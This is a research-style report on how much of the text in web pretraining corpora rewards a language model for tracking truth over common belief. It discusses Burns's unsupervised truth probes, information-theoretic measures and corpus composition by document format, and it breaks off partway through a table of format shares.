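# How much of web-scale training text depends on whether its claims are true

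## The question and why the share matters

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers first train it on a pretraining corpus, a large body of writing drawn mostly from the web, such as news reports, product pages, forum threads, encyclopedia articles and stories. Software splits the writing into tokens, each a word or part of a word. At each position in a document, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token the author wrote. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, call this density estimation, the statistical term for fitting a probability distribution to data. A base model, one that has only been pretrained, approximates the distribution of its training text.

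People wrote most web-scale training text, and they usually write what they believe. Their beliefs about ordinary matters are usually right but sometimes wrong, and occasionally many people are wrong in the same way. The question is how much of the text would be easier to predict for someone who knew the facts than for someone who knew only what authors tend to believe. The answer affects whether training on this text rewards a model for distinguishing what is true from what people believe.

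### What next-token prediction rewards

Language models are trained to lower a score called the loss. If the model gave probability p to the token that the author wrote, the loss at that position is −log₂ p bits, whether or not the sentence is true. The loss is one bit for a probability of 1/2, two bits for 1/4, ten bits for 1/1024, and zero for a probability of 1. Over many similar passages, the average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies with which authors write each continuation.

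Many people believe the false claim "A person normally uses 10 percent of the brain." *Truthful AI* (2021) lists the question of how much of the brain a human uses among those on which GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, reproduced human misconceptions. In an invented example, 100 pages in a corpus contain a sentence of this form, and 90 of them give the figure as 10 while ten give it as 100. A model that puts probability 0.9 on "10" and 0.1 on "100" has an average loss of 0.47 bits at that position. If the two probabilities are swapped, so that the model favours the correct figure, the average loss rises to about 3.0 bits. Training would push this second model back towards the error, however much neuroscience it had learned. *Truthful AI* likewise concludes that GPT-3 probably repeats common falsehoods because it is good at its training objective.

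The best prediction also depends on who is writing. Well into a neurology textbook, "100" is the better guess, while in an advertisement for a memory course, "10" is almost certain. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) describes prediction as inferring something like the beliefs and intentions behind a text and using them to guess what follows. Once the predictor has inferred what sort of author wrote the brain sentence, facts about the brain don't improve its guess. It helps instead to know that many people believe the 10 percent figure.

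*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) already pointed out that a likely sentence need not be correct, and that web text is full of false statements, partly because it includes novels, poems and jokes that were never meant to be factual, and partly because it includes misinformation. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes the problem as a mismatch between the pretraining task and telling the truth. *TruthfulQA* (2021), a benchmark built on questions that people often get wrong, introduced the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that is likely under the model's training text. A multiplication error is different because it occurs when the model hasn't learned the text well enough, so a larger model should make fewer of them. Imitative falsehoods already fit the text, so size alone is no reason to expect them to disappear.

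The early scores on that benchmark are now out of date. *AI Deception* (2023) reported that GPT-4 answered fewer than 60 percent of the benchmark's multiple-choice questions correctly. Developers have since relied heavily on post-training, in which they refine a base model, often with human or automated feedback. Kalai and colleagues cite several post-training techniques that reduce conspiracy theories and common misconceptions in a model's answers. These techniques change the finished system's output, but they don't change what pretraining rewarded.

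False text is only one source of false output. Kalai and colleagues prove that a well-fitted base model will make some errors even if every sentence in its corpus is true, because some facts follow no learnable pattern. If 20 percent of the birthdays in a corpus appear there exactly once, they expect a base model to get at least 20 percent of birthday facts wrong. We therefore can't infer a corpus's error rate from the error rate of a model trained on it, and an estimate of how much the truth of the text matters has to start from the text.

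### Burns's argument, and his worry

The question in its present form dates to December 2022 and the work of Collin Burns, then at UC Berkeley. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to tell from a model's internal activity whether a statement is true, without using labelled examples or relying on the model's own answers. In a post that month, Burns explained the reasoning behind the method and its weak points in more detail.

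Neural networks tend to develop internal features that help with their task. Language models track sentiment, for instance, because another gloomy sentence usually follows a gloomy paragraph. Burns argued that truth should help in the same way, since a document that has been accurate so far will probably stay accurate, and a model that registers this accuracy can predict the rest better. The paper reports some sign of this. When the researchers placed a run of wrongly answered questions before the test question, the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, as one would expect if earlier wrong answers made the model predict more of them. However, accuracy barely changed for most of the models they tested.

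Burns then extended the argument to questions that a future model could answer but no human could. If a text lists such questions with their correct answers, a good enough predictor should expect the next answer to be correct too, so it needs to have the correct answer available. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) makes the milder claim that, because tracking truth is useful in many contexts, the hypothesis that models represent it internally should be taken seriously.

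To find such a representation without labels, Burns and colleagues used logic. Their method turns each yes-no question into a pair of statements, one with the answer "yes" and one with "no", and fits a probe, a small formula that converts the model's internal activity into a probability that a statement is true. Call the two probabilities p⁺ and p⁻. The fitting minimises, on average over the questions,

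(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The left-hand term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The right-hand term stops the probe from giving every statement a probability of one half. The researchers used labels only in the last step, when they used the test answers to decide which end of the scale meant "true".

Other things besides truth satisfy this formula. Suppose a model has a feature for "most people would say that this is true". People who answer yes to a question generally don't also answer no, so the two probabilities add up to one, and on familiar questions both are near zero or one. The formula therefore scores this feature as well as one that represents whether a claim is true. Burns called both kinds truth-like features. He guessed that the models of 2022 represented only, very roughly, "what a human would say" is true.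 A much more capable model might also represent its own best estimate of the facts, and he worried that a method without labels would then find the human version and miss the model's own estimate.

He thought that questions too hard for people could help distinguish a model's own knowledge from its representation of human opinion. If a model holds only a few truth-like features, one could list them all and test each on such questions. The feature for human opinion should stay near 50/50, while a feature that carries the model's own knowledge should give a firm yes or no.

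One commenter doubted that human opinion would look so uncertain. People who have been deceived, or who have missed a subtle detail, often believe they have all the relevant information, and an accurate model of them would be coherent, confident and wrong. Burns replied that the tester can pick questions on which people have no real opinion, and the commenter granted that this might work. Such questions do help to tell two features apart, but only if the model has developed both.

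Another reader challenged that assumption, arguing that if knowing the truth doesn't help predict tokens any better than knowing the worldview of the best, generally accurate authors, then a model is under little pressure to represent anything more and will share those authors' mistakes. Burns agreed that this was probably right by default in many settings. But he maintained that the truth does improve prediction in at least some settings, and suspected that this would be enough. Neither of them estimated how many settings that would be.

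The worry applies to newer methods too. In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues, including Burns, built a label-free algorithm that is competitive with training on human labels on TruthfulQA's misconceptions. The full paper, *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), also describes a limit. The researchers invented a preference for poems that mention the sun, but asked the model only which of two poems was better. The algorithm failed because mentioning the sun was not part of the model's notion of a good poem. A label-free method can recover only a concept that already stands out inside the model. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) list human beliefs among the features that may stand out more than truth. None of the techniques they tried was reliable on data containing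 such features.

### From share to pressure

Training strengthens a feature to the extent that it lowers the loss, and on most tokens, knowing the facts lowers the loss as much as knowing what the author believes. For example, a page that gives the year of the Battle of Hastings will almost always give 1066. Knowing the year and knowing that authors believe it was 1066 are equally helpful, and one stored association is enough for both. On the brain sentence, knowing what the author believes helps more. Knowing the facts lowers the loss further only where the facts and the author's likely belief suggest different words and the author wrote the word that fits the facts.

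Some text depends on what actually happened, not only on what its author believed beforehand. A class of pupils may be sure that a heavy ball falls faster than a light one, then drop both from a window, see them land together, and write that down. A predictor with an excellent model of the pupils' beliefs but none of falling bodies would predict the wrong result in their lab report. Authors can likewise report measurements, test results and outcomes of events that they did not expect.

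The more common these tokens are, the more pressure there is on a model to represent truth separately from opinion. Suppose, again with invented figures, that they make up one token in 10,000 and that knowing the fact saves two bits on each. The average loss falls by only 0.0002 bits per token, but the saving over a trillion-token corpus is 200 million bits. At one token in ten million, the saving is 200,000 bits, and a model with limited capacity could lower its loss more by using that capacity elsewhere. Even an estimate good only to the nearest power of ten would therefore be informative, but no published study has measured the share.

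A model may track truth more or less closely than the training pressure would suggest. The corpus may give it no way to learn the facts in question, such as birthdays that appear only once. Burns allowed that a model might have good information about the world but never connect it to the truth of the sentence it is processing. A model could also get by on a patchwork of group opinions, such as what doctors think or what one party's supporters think, and apply each where it fits. Another commenter thought the crux was how simple it is to decode the truth from a model's internal activity, compared with decoding whatever answer gives the lowest loss. Burns put the odds that a superhuman model would represent truth in the relevant sense at about 75 to 80 percent, but most of that depended on allowing that developers might first have to prompt it suitably or tweak its training.

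A model could form a record of the facts even if that record directly improves prediction on hardly any tokens, because it would also help predict authors who are wrong. Even a fantasy novel breaks only a few rules; water stays wet in it and fire still burns. It may therefore take less capacity to store one account of the world, and treat each author's mistakes as small departures from it, than to store a separate account for every kind of author. The share measures only the direct incentive, so a small share would weaken Burns's argument from usefulness without refuting his conclusion.

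This report first describes the ways a token can depend on a fact. It then sorts a corpus by document type, finds the claims and the tokens that carry them, and measures how often the claims are false, using misinformation studies for comparison. Finally, it distinguishes the fact from what the author probably believed, combines the figures into ranges, and checks the result against what researchers have found inside trained models.

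## Three ways a token can depend on a fact

Suppose that a local historian writes on her website that the town bridge opened in 1887. The bridge opened in some year, she formed a belief about which year it was, and she typed that year. Let F be the fact, B the author's belief, X the token she wrote, and C the context, meaning everything on the page before that token. The chain runs

F → B → X

and the context gives a reader clues about each part of it. If the historian misread a ledger and believes that the bridge opened in 1878, she writes 1878. The true year can affect the page only by affecting what she believes.

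Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, describe a whole corpus in this way, but add a link at the start of the chain. They assume that authors fall into clusters, called personas, whose members share a style and a tendency to be right or wrong. The BBC and the New York Times, for example, would belong to one cluster. The persona shapes the author, and the author's beliefs and style shape the text, so here too the truth affects the text only through authors.

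### What the fact adds to the belief

Mutual information measures how strongly a token depends on something. It is the drop, in bits, in the average loss of the best possible predictor of the token when that thing is added to the predictor's input. It is never negative, because the predictor can still make the same predictions as before.

Conditional mutual information is the same drop in uncertainty when you already know something else. Hearing that a train left late helps you guess when it will arrive, but hardly helps if you already know where the train is now.

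Write H(X | C) for the lowest average loss that a predictor can reach from the context alone, and add to the list after the bar whatever else it knows. Then

I(X; F | C) = H(X | C) − H(X | C, F)

I(X; F | C, B) = H(X | C, B) − H(X | C, B, F)

The lower line describes a predictor that is already given the author's beliefs. It equals zero for a sincere statement. Someone who knows the historian believes the bridge opened in 1878 expects her to write "1878", and learning that it actually opened in 1887 doesn't change that expectation.

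On this strict reading, almost nothing that people assert depends on the truth once we know what they believe. This holds for lies too if B also includes the liar's intentions, since a lie depends on what the liar believes and what he wants others to believe. The exceptions are strings that no one writes or reads before they are published, such as readings that a weather station uploads automatically or a program's output that someone pastes in unread.

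The same is true when the result is surprising. By the time the pupils in the falling-ball example write their report, their belief matches what they saw, so anyone who knew that belief could predict the report without knowing any physics.

### The predictor has to guess the belief

A language model never observes B. It has only the context, and from that it has to infer what the author probably believes. The fact can then help as evidence. If local historians usually get dates right, someone who learns that the bridge opened in 1887 can guess that this historian believes so too, and will predict her sentence better. I(X; F | C) can therefore be well above zero even where I(X; F | C, B) is exactly zero. For a sincere author it always lies within these limits:

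0 ≤ I(X; F | C) ≤ I(X; B | C)

The value has an upper limit because the fact affects the word only through the author's belief. Knowing the fact therefore can't help predict the word more than knowing the belief would. The value is zero if authors' beliefs are unrelated to the fact, or if the context already determines the word, as it would if the historian had put the year in her page title.

Models learn to infer hidden properties of whoever or whatever produced a text. *Language Models as Agent Models* illustrates this with an invented encyclopedia written by equal numbers of three types of author. Types A and B each have their own coherent set of beliefs, type O has no coherent viewpoint, and a single author writes each article. A small network trained on the articles produced new ones, of which 31 percent fitted a type-A author, 33 percent a type-B author, and the remaining 36 percent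 only a type-O author. The encyclopedia as a whole contradicts itself, but the network learned to keep to one type of author within an article. Its training did not reward it for finding out whether type-A or type-B authors were right.

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), describe a more direct test by Shai and colleagues, who trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on sequences from a process with hidden states. The networks' internal activity came to encode probabilities over those states. An author's belief is also a hidden state that shapes visible text, although it is far harder to infer than the states in that experiment.

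### Three shares to count

These definitions allow three different counts of tokens. The *fact-sensitive share* is the share of tokens that are easier to predict for someone who knows the relevant fact than for someone who doesn't. For a token x in context c, the saving from knowing fact f is

log₂ [ p(x | c, f) / p(x | c) ]

and the token counts if this is above zero. In practice one would set a small threshold, so that trivial savings don't count. The average of the savings and losses over all tokens is I(X; F | C).

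The count also depends on what else a reader who lacks the fact is assumed to know. Here, that reader knows the language and how people write, but not this fact or what people say about it. The "1066" on a page about the Battle of Hastings therefore counts, because that reader would have to guess among many years. This count is generous, because knowing what authors believe about the date would help just as much as knowing the date itself.

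The *divergence share* is narrower in this respect. It is the share of tokens where the true word differs from the one that fits the author's expected belief. The expected belief is what a reader would guess the author believes, based on the context and on what people usually write. It can differ from the author's actual belief, B. In an advertisement for a memory course, the expected belief is that people use "10" percent of their brains, while the true figure is "100", so the token counts toward the divergence share whichever figure the advertiser wrote.

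The *truth-decided share* is the part of the divergence share in which the truth gives the better prediction. The lab report belongs here because the pupils wrote down what happened rather than what pupils usually expect.

The truth-decided share is the overlap between the fact-sensitive share and the divergence share. Every truth-decided token is fact-sensitive, because the author wrote the word that fits the fact. The other tokens in the divergence share are not fact-sensitive. If the advertiser wrote "10", for example, knowing about the brain didn't make that figure any easier to predict. Most fact-sensitive tokens probably lie outside the divergence share, because people believe what is true on ordinary matters like the date of a battle. Of the three shares, the truth-decided share is the one that bears on whether a model gains from representing truth separately from opinion.

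### A question that one author in ten gets wrong

Take an invented question with two possible answers, which a corpus answers many thousands of times. Ninety percent of authors give the right answer, and the other ten percent all make the same mistake. A predictor that knows only these frequencies puts 0.9 on the right answer and 0.1 on the wrong one. Its average loss is

0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits

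This is the same figure as in the earlier brain example, where the majority was wrong.

A predictor that could also identify which authors err would have zero loss, because it would predict the mistake from those authors and the right answer from everyone else. The 0.47 bits therefore comes entirely from uncertainty about authors, and more knowledge of the subject would not reduce it. A real model has only partial clues about who is reliable, so it would remove only part of this loss.

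A predictor that has the right answer can still do badly if it overestimates how often authors write it. If it puts 0.99 on the right answer, it does slightly better on nine pages in ten and much worse on the tenth, and its average loss rises from 0.47 to 0.68 bits. At 0.999 the loss is 1.00 bit, the same as giving each of the two answers a probability of 0.5. At complete certainty the loss is infinite. Having the right answer does no harm in itself, but the predictor has to combine it with an accurate estimate of how often authors get this question right to bring the loss back to 0.47 bits.

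The same example shows why a corpus's error rate is not the same as its divergence share. One token in ten here is false. If nothing in the context distinguishes the authors, the best guess is that each one believes the right answer, so the truth and the expected belief never differ. If the context reveals which authors are wrong, the truth and the expected belief differ on a tenth of the tokens, and those authors write the mistake. No token is truth-decided in either case.

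A token can be truth-decided even if knowing the truth doesn't improve prediction on average. In the brain example, 90 pages gave the figure as 10 and ten gave it as 100. Without clues about the authors, the truth and the expected belief differ on all 100 pages, and the truth gives the better prediction on ten of them. But a predictor that already has these frequencies gains nothing from learning that 100 is correct, because it still can't tell which ten pages will give that figure. The truth-decided share counts the places where the truth could help a predictor that already knows what people believe. How many bits the truth saves depends on what else the predictor knows.

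A model can use clues about authors only if it carries what it learns about someone on one topic over to another. Joshi and colleagues tested this with a small transformer and equations by invented authors. Each arithmetic symbol had two possible meanings, and the researchers randomly chose one as true. Truthful authors used the true meaning at least 80 percent of the time, and untruthful authors at most 20 percent. The trained model was then tested on new authors it had seen using only some of the symbols. When some authors in the training data were truthful across all symbols, the model gave true answers more probability for the more truthful new authors. Without such a group, its results varied widely.

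The model can learn who makes errors this way without knowing what is true apart from what a group of authors writes. The researchers chose the true meanings at random, so the model had nothing to learn except the habits of the truthful group.

### Facts stated often and facts worked out

A model can predict a frequently stated fact from frequencies alone. Once it has learned which answer most pages give to a question, also recording that the answer is true doesn't improve its predictions.

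Some claims have never appeared on a page before. Someone might write out the product of 4,817 and 263, or work out the weekday of an obscure event from its date. The model has no usual answer to copy, but it may be able to derive the answer from other things it has learned.

Suppose that a new question of this kind has two equally plausible answers, and that authors again get it right nine times in ten. A predictor that can't work out the answer has a loss of one bit. A predictor that can, and gives that answer a 90% probability to match the authors' reliability, has an average loss of 0.47 bits. Working out the truth therefore reduces the loss by about 0.53 bits per question on average. It lowers the loss by 0.85 bits when the author is right and raises it by 2.32 bits when the author is wrong. The table compares the two situations.

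| What the predictor knows | Average loss, question answered often (bits) | Average loss, new question (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| The usual answers and how common each one is | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| The usual answers and which authors err | 0 | 1.00 |
| The truth, and that authors are right nine times in ten | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| The truth, with 99 percent confidence that authors write it | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| The truth and which authors err | 0 | 0 |

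On the new question, knowing exactly who makes mistakes is useless without knowing the correct answer. Knowing the correct answer also helps more when there are more possible answers. If 100 answers are equally plausible and mistakes are spread evenly over the 99 wrong ones, working out the correct answer saves about 5.5 bits.

The strict reading still holds here, because the author who multiplied the two numbers believed the result, and that belief is all a predictor would need. But if nobody has written the product down, the model can't have memorized what authors believe it to be, and the most direct way to predict their answer is to multiply the numbers. Training then rewards working out the truth, though it doesn't reward distinguishing the truth from what a competent author would believe. The model can't work out facts that don't follow from anything else, such as birthdays.

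False answers can also follow from rules. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained models on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The test divided the probability a model gave the correct solution by the total probability it gave that solution and all the wrong ones the error generator could have produced. A model that matched the training frequencies would score 50 percent.

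When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) scored 59.0 percent. When every error of a given type followed one false rule, it scored 48.8 percent, or 49.3 percent after correcting for solution length. Larger models, with up to 3.08 billion parameters, showed the same contrast on new problems, scoring about 55 to 57 percent with random errors and about 50 percent with a consistent false rule. Models of these sizes scored above 96 percent on new problems when trained only on correct solutions, so they were able to derive the right answers under that condition.

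The advantage of the correct answer thus seems to depend on how predictable its rivals are. A model can learn a consistent false rule just as it learns the correct one, but it can't predict a random error from the problem. Krestnikov found much the same on Wikipedia paragraphs with systematic substitutions, such as "Japan" for every "France", where models preferred the original paragraph no more often than chance. The exception was a false rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in a derivation. The correct answer scored 55.6 percent against it, and the experiments don't explain why. The models are small and most of the text is artificial, so the percentages can't be assumed to hold for a commercial system.

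The experiments also show how scattered errors can make a model look more truthful than it is. If half of writers give the correct answer and the other half are spread evenly over ten different mistakes, each mistake has a probability of five percent. A model that copies these frequencies will give the correct answer a higher probability than any single mistake. An 86-million-parameter model appeared to favour the correct solution in 87.4 percent of cases when that solution was compared with just one wrong one. For the same reason, scattered mistakes add to a corpus's error rate without adding much to its divergence share. The expected belief moves away from the truth only when many people make the same mistake, or when the context points to a particular one.

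### Whether pretraining has a standard of truth

Being right helps a model when the questions are new. Even so, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Are Language Models Rational?* that pretraining doesn't hold a model's internal states to a standard of truth. They start from how belief differs from other mental states. There is nothing wrong with imagining that you are the head chef of a French restaurant when you aren't, but if you believe it, your belief is defective simply because it is false.

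Pretraining adjusts a model's internal states so that its probabilities match the training text. On one view, such a state is defective only if it makes those probabilities worse. The states may still represent the world, and a model may even build a true picture of it because this helps it predict. But if a simpler, false picture had predicted the text better, that picture would not have been defective. On this view, a model with only ordinary pretraining therefore has no beliefs.

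They make a similar point about consistency. People should have consistent beliefs because the world they learn from contains no contradictions, but a model learns from text that contains many, and should reproduce them if it learns that text well.

This argument is more careful than the older objection that a system which only predicts words can't be sensitive to truth at all. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023) discusses versions of that objection by Bender and colleagues and by Shanahan. It compares the model to an investor who may care only about her returns but still has beliefs about companies, because she needs them to make money. Tracking the truth could likewise be a means of predicting text. The paper doesn't claim that it must be, since some tasks put little pressure on anyone to have accurate beliefs, and it treats the question as largely empirical. Hofweber and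 colleagues can accept all of this, because they already allow that truth may be useful as a means.

The 90/10 question supports them where the answer is already common in the corpus. A state that records only that nine in ten writers give this answer fully meets the training objective without representing which answer is true. A state that represents the right answer but is overconfident does worse on that objective.

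On the new question, a false state does increase the loss. A predictor that works out the wrong answer and gives it a probability of 0.9 has an average loss of about 3.0 bits, against 0.47 for one that works out the right answer. Training strongly favours the truth here only because most authors are right. If nine in ten authors applied the same false rule, a predictor that followed that rule would have the lower loss. Krestnikov observed this reversal. When 60 percent of the solutions followed a consistent false rule, models preferred the false solution in 72 percent of comparisons, rising to 90 percent when 80 percent of the solutions followed it.

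So Hofweber and colleagues seem right that the text sets the standard. Training can still strongly reward tracking the truth wherever authors are accurate and the model can't rely on their recorded answers. Their conclusion applies only to ordinary pretraining. They allow that a model's states could acquire truth as a standard if developers reward truthful answers after pretraining, connect the model to a camera, or deliberately select true text for it to learn from. Text that happens to be mostly true would not be enough. They also note a difficulty with rewards from human raters, who can only reward what they believe to be true.

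Another tradition in philosophy makes the standard depend on the history of selection. An internal state has the function of tracking whatever it was useful to track when selection favoured it. For example, toads have states that respond to small, dark, moving objects, which helped them catch more flies. Natural selection rewards only survival and reproduction, yet these states still represent something in the toad's surroundings. Goldstein and Levinstein apply this account to language models. They argue that training can likewise select for states that track features of the world, even though it rewards only prediction.

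The toad example also shows the limit of this reply. On the account they describe, the toad's states represent small, dark, moving objects, which include flies but also other things. Similarly, when the truth and common opinion agree, selection doesn't settle which of the two a model's state tracks.

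## Choosing a corpus and sorting its documents by kind

The fact-sensitive, divergence and truth-decided shares are fractions of the tokens in a corpus, so they depend on what the corpus contains. A corpus that is half computer code has a smaller share of tokens like the year a bridge opened than a corpus of encyclopedia articles. Estimating these shares therefore has to start with choosing a corpus, deciding how to count its text, and recording the kinds of document it contains.

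### Raw crawl, filtered set or full mixture

Most web-scale training sets start from the archive of the Common Crawl Foundation, which has collected more than 250 billion web pages over 18 years. In *Essential-Web v1.0*, Hojel, Pust and colleagues (2025) began with 248.4 billion documents from 101 snapshots of the web. Removing exact copies left 91.7 billion, and removing near-copies within each snapshot left 70.5 billion. A filter for English cut this to 34.8 billion. Filtering out very short, repetitive or garbled pages left 23.6 billion documents, which hold 24 trillion tokens.

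Fewer than one in ten of the original documents remained, and most of those removed were copies. An estimate for the raw crawl would largely reflect which pages get copied or saved again. A page that stayed online unchanged for years could count once for every snapshot that includes it.

Developers often filter a cleaned crawl further. FineWeb-Edu, a public set of about 1.3 trillion tokens, keeps pages that a small model rates highly for educational value. DCLM-baseline, with about 3.65 trillion tokens, keeps the 10% of documents that score as most similar to a reference collection made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4.

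The ideal corpus for this question would be the full mixture on which a developer trains a commercial model, but Hojel and colleagues point out that even developers who release a model's weights rarely disclose its training data. The mixture can change the answer a great deal. Hojel and colleagues trained one of their two base models on a mixture with half its tokens from web text and half from Python code. If code contains almost no claims about the world, every share measured on the web text is halved for that model's full mixture.

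### Documents, tokens and repeats

The training loss is an average over tokens, so a long page counts for more than a short one. Based on the sizes that Hojel and colleagues report, their science and technology subset contains about 4.2 percent of the documents in the cleaned crawl but 7.3 percent of the tokens. A stricter selection of programming pages contains 0.18 percent of the documents and 0.60 percent of the tokens, so counting documents would understate its weight in training by a factor of more than three.

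Training may also use some documents several times. To compare sets of mathematics pages, Hojel and colleagues trained a model on 320 billion tokens of general web text and then on 80 billion tokens from one of the sets. One set, OpenWebMath, has only 12 billion tokens, so training must have passed through it between six and seven times. Mathematics makes up about 0.5 percent of the documents in the crawl, but OpenWebMath supplied a fifth of this model's training tokens.

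A measure of the pressure on a model should count each token as many times as the model trains on it. Encyclopedia-style articles make up 3.6 percent of the tokens in one cleaned crawl, but they would make up 13 percent of the training tokens if a developer used them four times and everything else once. Repetition can also weaken the pressure from each token. By the fourth pass, the model may have memorized the page well enough to predict its dates and names without any other knowledge of the subject, and then knowing the fact saves fewer bits.

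The simplest starting point is a cleaned English web crawl with copies removed, measured in tokens, with each document counted once. No commercial developer uses exactly this, but researchers have published the share of each kind of document in such a corpus, and one can adjust those shares for filters, added code or repeats.

### How researchers label the pages

Those shares come from *Organize the Web*, in which Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) cleaned 1.6 trillion tokens of Common Crawl text down to 200 billion and labeled each page with one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats. The topic is the page's subject, such as health or sport. The format describes the page's style, purpose and origin, which is close to what "document kind" means here.

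The researchers developed the categories by reviewing existing web directories, asking the large language model Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct to sort sample pages, and revising the definitions where its answers were poor or uncertain. For example, the model often couldn't tell a comment section from a discussion forum, so they merged the two. Running such a large model on the whole corpus would have cost too much, so they trained a 140-million-parameter classifier to imitate it. They trained the classifier first on a million labels from a cheaper model and then on 80,000 from the large one.

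Each page gets only the label of its most prominent format, so if a news report is followed by a few reader comments, the whole page, including the comments, counts as a news article.

Topic labels alone would not be enough, because a page about vitamins can be a research paper, a shop listing or a personal diary. Wettig and colleagues found an overlap of only 0.10 between topic and format, using mutual information rescaled to run from 0 for unrelated labels to 1 for identical ones. They also clustered pages automatically by text similarity. The clusters overlapped with topic at 0.46 but with format at only 0.13, so they mostly reflect a page's subject rather than its format.

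*Essential-Web v1.0* applies a similar method to far more text. The researchers used a 32-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, to label about 105 million documents. They then trained a half-billion-parameter model on those labels and used it to label all 23.6 billion documents. Each document has labels in twelve categories, including subject, reasoning depth, reading level and technical correctness. Two of the categories cover document type. One uses the formats of Wettig and colleagues, and the other is the team's own list, which separates government pages from legal ones, for example. A document can have a second label in any category where one doesn't describe it well.

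*propella-1* (Idahl, Droste and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of small models that label a document for 18 properties at once. One property is content type, which has 18 possible values, and a document can have several of them. Others cover commercial bias, information density and how quickly the content goes out of date. The team has released just over three billion sets of labels. More than half are for German, Spanish, French, Italian, Swedish and Finnish documents in FineWeb-2, a web collection. The English labels for ordinary web pages cover only the high-quality part of another collection, Nemotron-CC, so they can't show what an unfiltered English crawl looks like.

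The labels vary widely by source. Among German documents, Idahl and colleagues rated 21.4 percent of those extracted from PDF files as excellent in quality, compared with 2.4 percent of those from FineWeb-2. They rated 7.4 percent of the PDFs as high in educational value, compared with 0.6 percent of the FineWeb-2 documents. Commercial bias and information density also varied considerably across six languages, even though all six had gone through the same FineWeb-2 cleaning. Shares from an English crawl may therefore be wrong for a multilingual one.

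Linguists also sort texts by register, meaning a text's situation and purpose, such as narrating, informing or instructing. Idahl and colleagues note that HPLT 3.0, a large multilingual web collection, includes register labels. Register is related to whether a page asserts anything, but it doesn't settle the question, since a news report and a short story can both be narratives. Combining register with content type would help. The *propella-1* labels cover about 695 million German and Finnish documents from HPLT 3.0 and include the original document identifiers, so researchers could match them to the register labels.

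### How far the labels can be trusted

Wettig and colleagues checked their small classifier against the large Llama model on 10,000 pages, counting only pages where the large model gave its chosen label a probability of at least 75 percent. For formats, 79 percent of the pages qualified. The classifier chose the same format as the large model on 91.8 percent of these pages, and on 80.5 percent for the format where it did worst. The large model itself repeated its format label on 97 percent of these pages when the researchers changed the order of the categories and examples in its instructions.

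The accuracy figure leaves out the other 21 percent of pages, which were hard for the large model to classify. Overall agreement would be about 73 percent if the classifier disagreed with the large model on all of those pages, and about 94 percent if it agreed on all of them.

Hojel and colleagues used a version of Cohen's kappa, a score that corrects for agreement by chance. If two labellers agree on a fraction Pₒ of documents and would agree on a fraction Pₑ by chance, then

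κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. They compared their small model with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 2,017 random documents. Its average kappa was 0.88 for the formats taken from *Organize the Web* and 0.83 for the team's own document types. Both are above its average of 0.71 over all twelve categories. The test was lenient, however, because each labeller could give two labels and a single match counted as agreement.

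The largest *propella-1* model scored 0.779 out of 1 for agreement with Gemini-3-Pro on 3,000 documents. This score averages several kinds of agreement over 17 properties, so it isn't comparable with the kappa scores and is only weak evidence of agreement on content type.

Language models produced the reference labels in all three projects. Idahl and colleagues warn that their models and the reference model may share biases, so high agreement would hide the errors they have in common. The agreement scores are evidence that the categories are clear enough for different models to apply in the same way, but weaker evidence that a careful human reader would sort the pages identically.

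### Shares by document kind

The table shows the share of tokens in each format in Wettig and colleagues' cleaned crawl, before and after they applied the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM filters to keep the highest-scoring 30 billion or so of its 200 billion tokens. The three groups are a judgement added for this estimate. The subtotals are sums of the published figures, which don't add up to exactly 100 because of rounding.

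The first group contains formats whose pages exist mainly to report how things are. Pages in the middle group combine such reports with opinion, instruction, persuasion or chat. Pages in the last group mostly tell stories, advertise, set terms or help readers navigate.

| Document kind | Cleaned crawl (%) | After FineWeb-Edu filter (%) | After DCLM filter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mostly asserting facts** | **30.6** | **52.8** | **30.7** |
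| News article | 9.0 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| Essays, profiles and other nonfiction | 6.6 | 13.7 | 11.0 |
| Encyclopedia-style article | 3.6 | 15.2 | 6.9 |
| News from an organisation | 3.4 | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| Academic writing | 2.7 | 9.7 | 4.9 |
| Tables, glossaries and other structured data | 2.1 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| "About" page of an organisation | 1.7 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| "About" page of a person | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
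| Frequently asked questions | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| **Mixed** | **56.0** | **39.5** | **60.2** |
| Personal blog | 22.9 | 16.2 | 26.0 |
| Product page | 11.5 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| Comment section or discussion forum | 8.3 | 4.4 | 12.4 |
| Tutorial | 3.6 | 6.7 | 5.1 |
| List-style article | 3.1 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Transcript of speech | 2.5 | 1.7 | 5.1 |
| User review | 1.9 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Question-and-answer forum | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
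| Customer support | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Technical documentation, including source code | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| **Mostly not asserting facts** | **13.5** | **7.8** | **8.7** |
| Content listing (site maps, search results) | 7.9 | 5.2 | 1.6 |
| Spam and advertisements | 2.2 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
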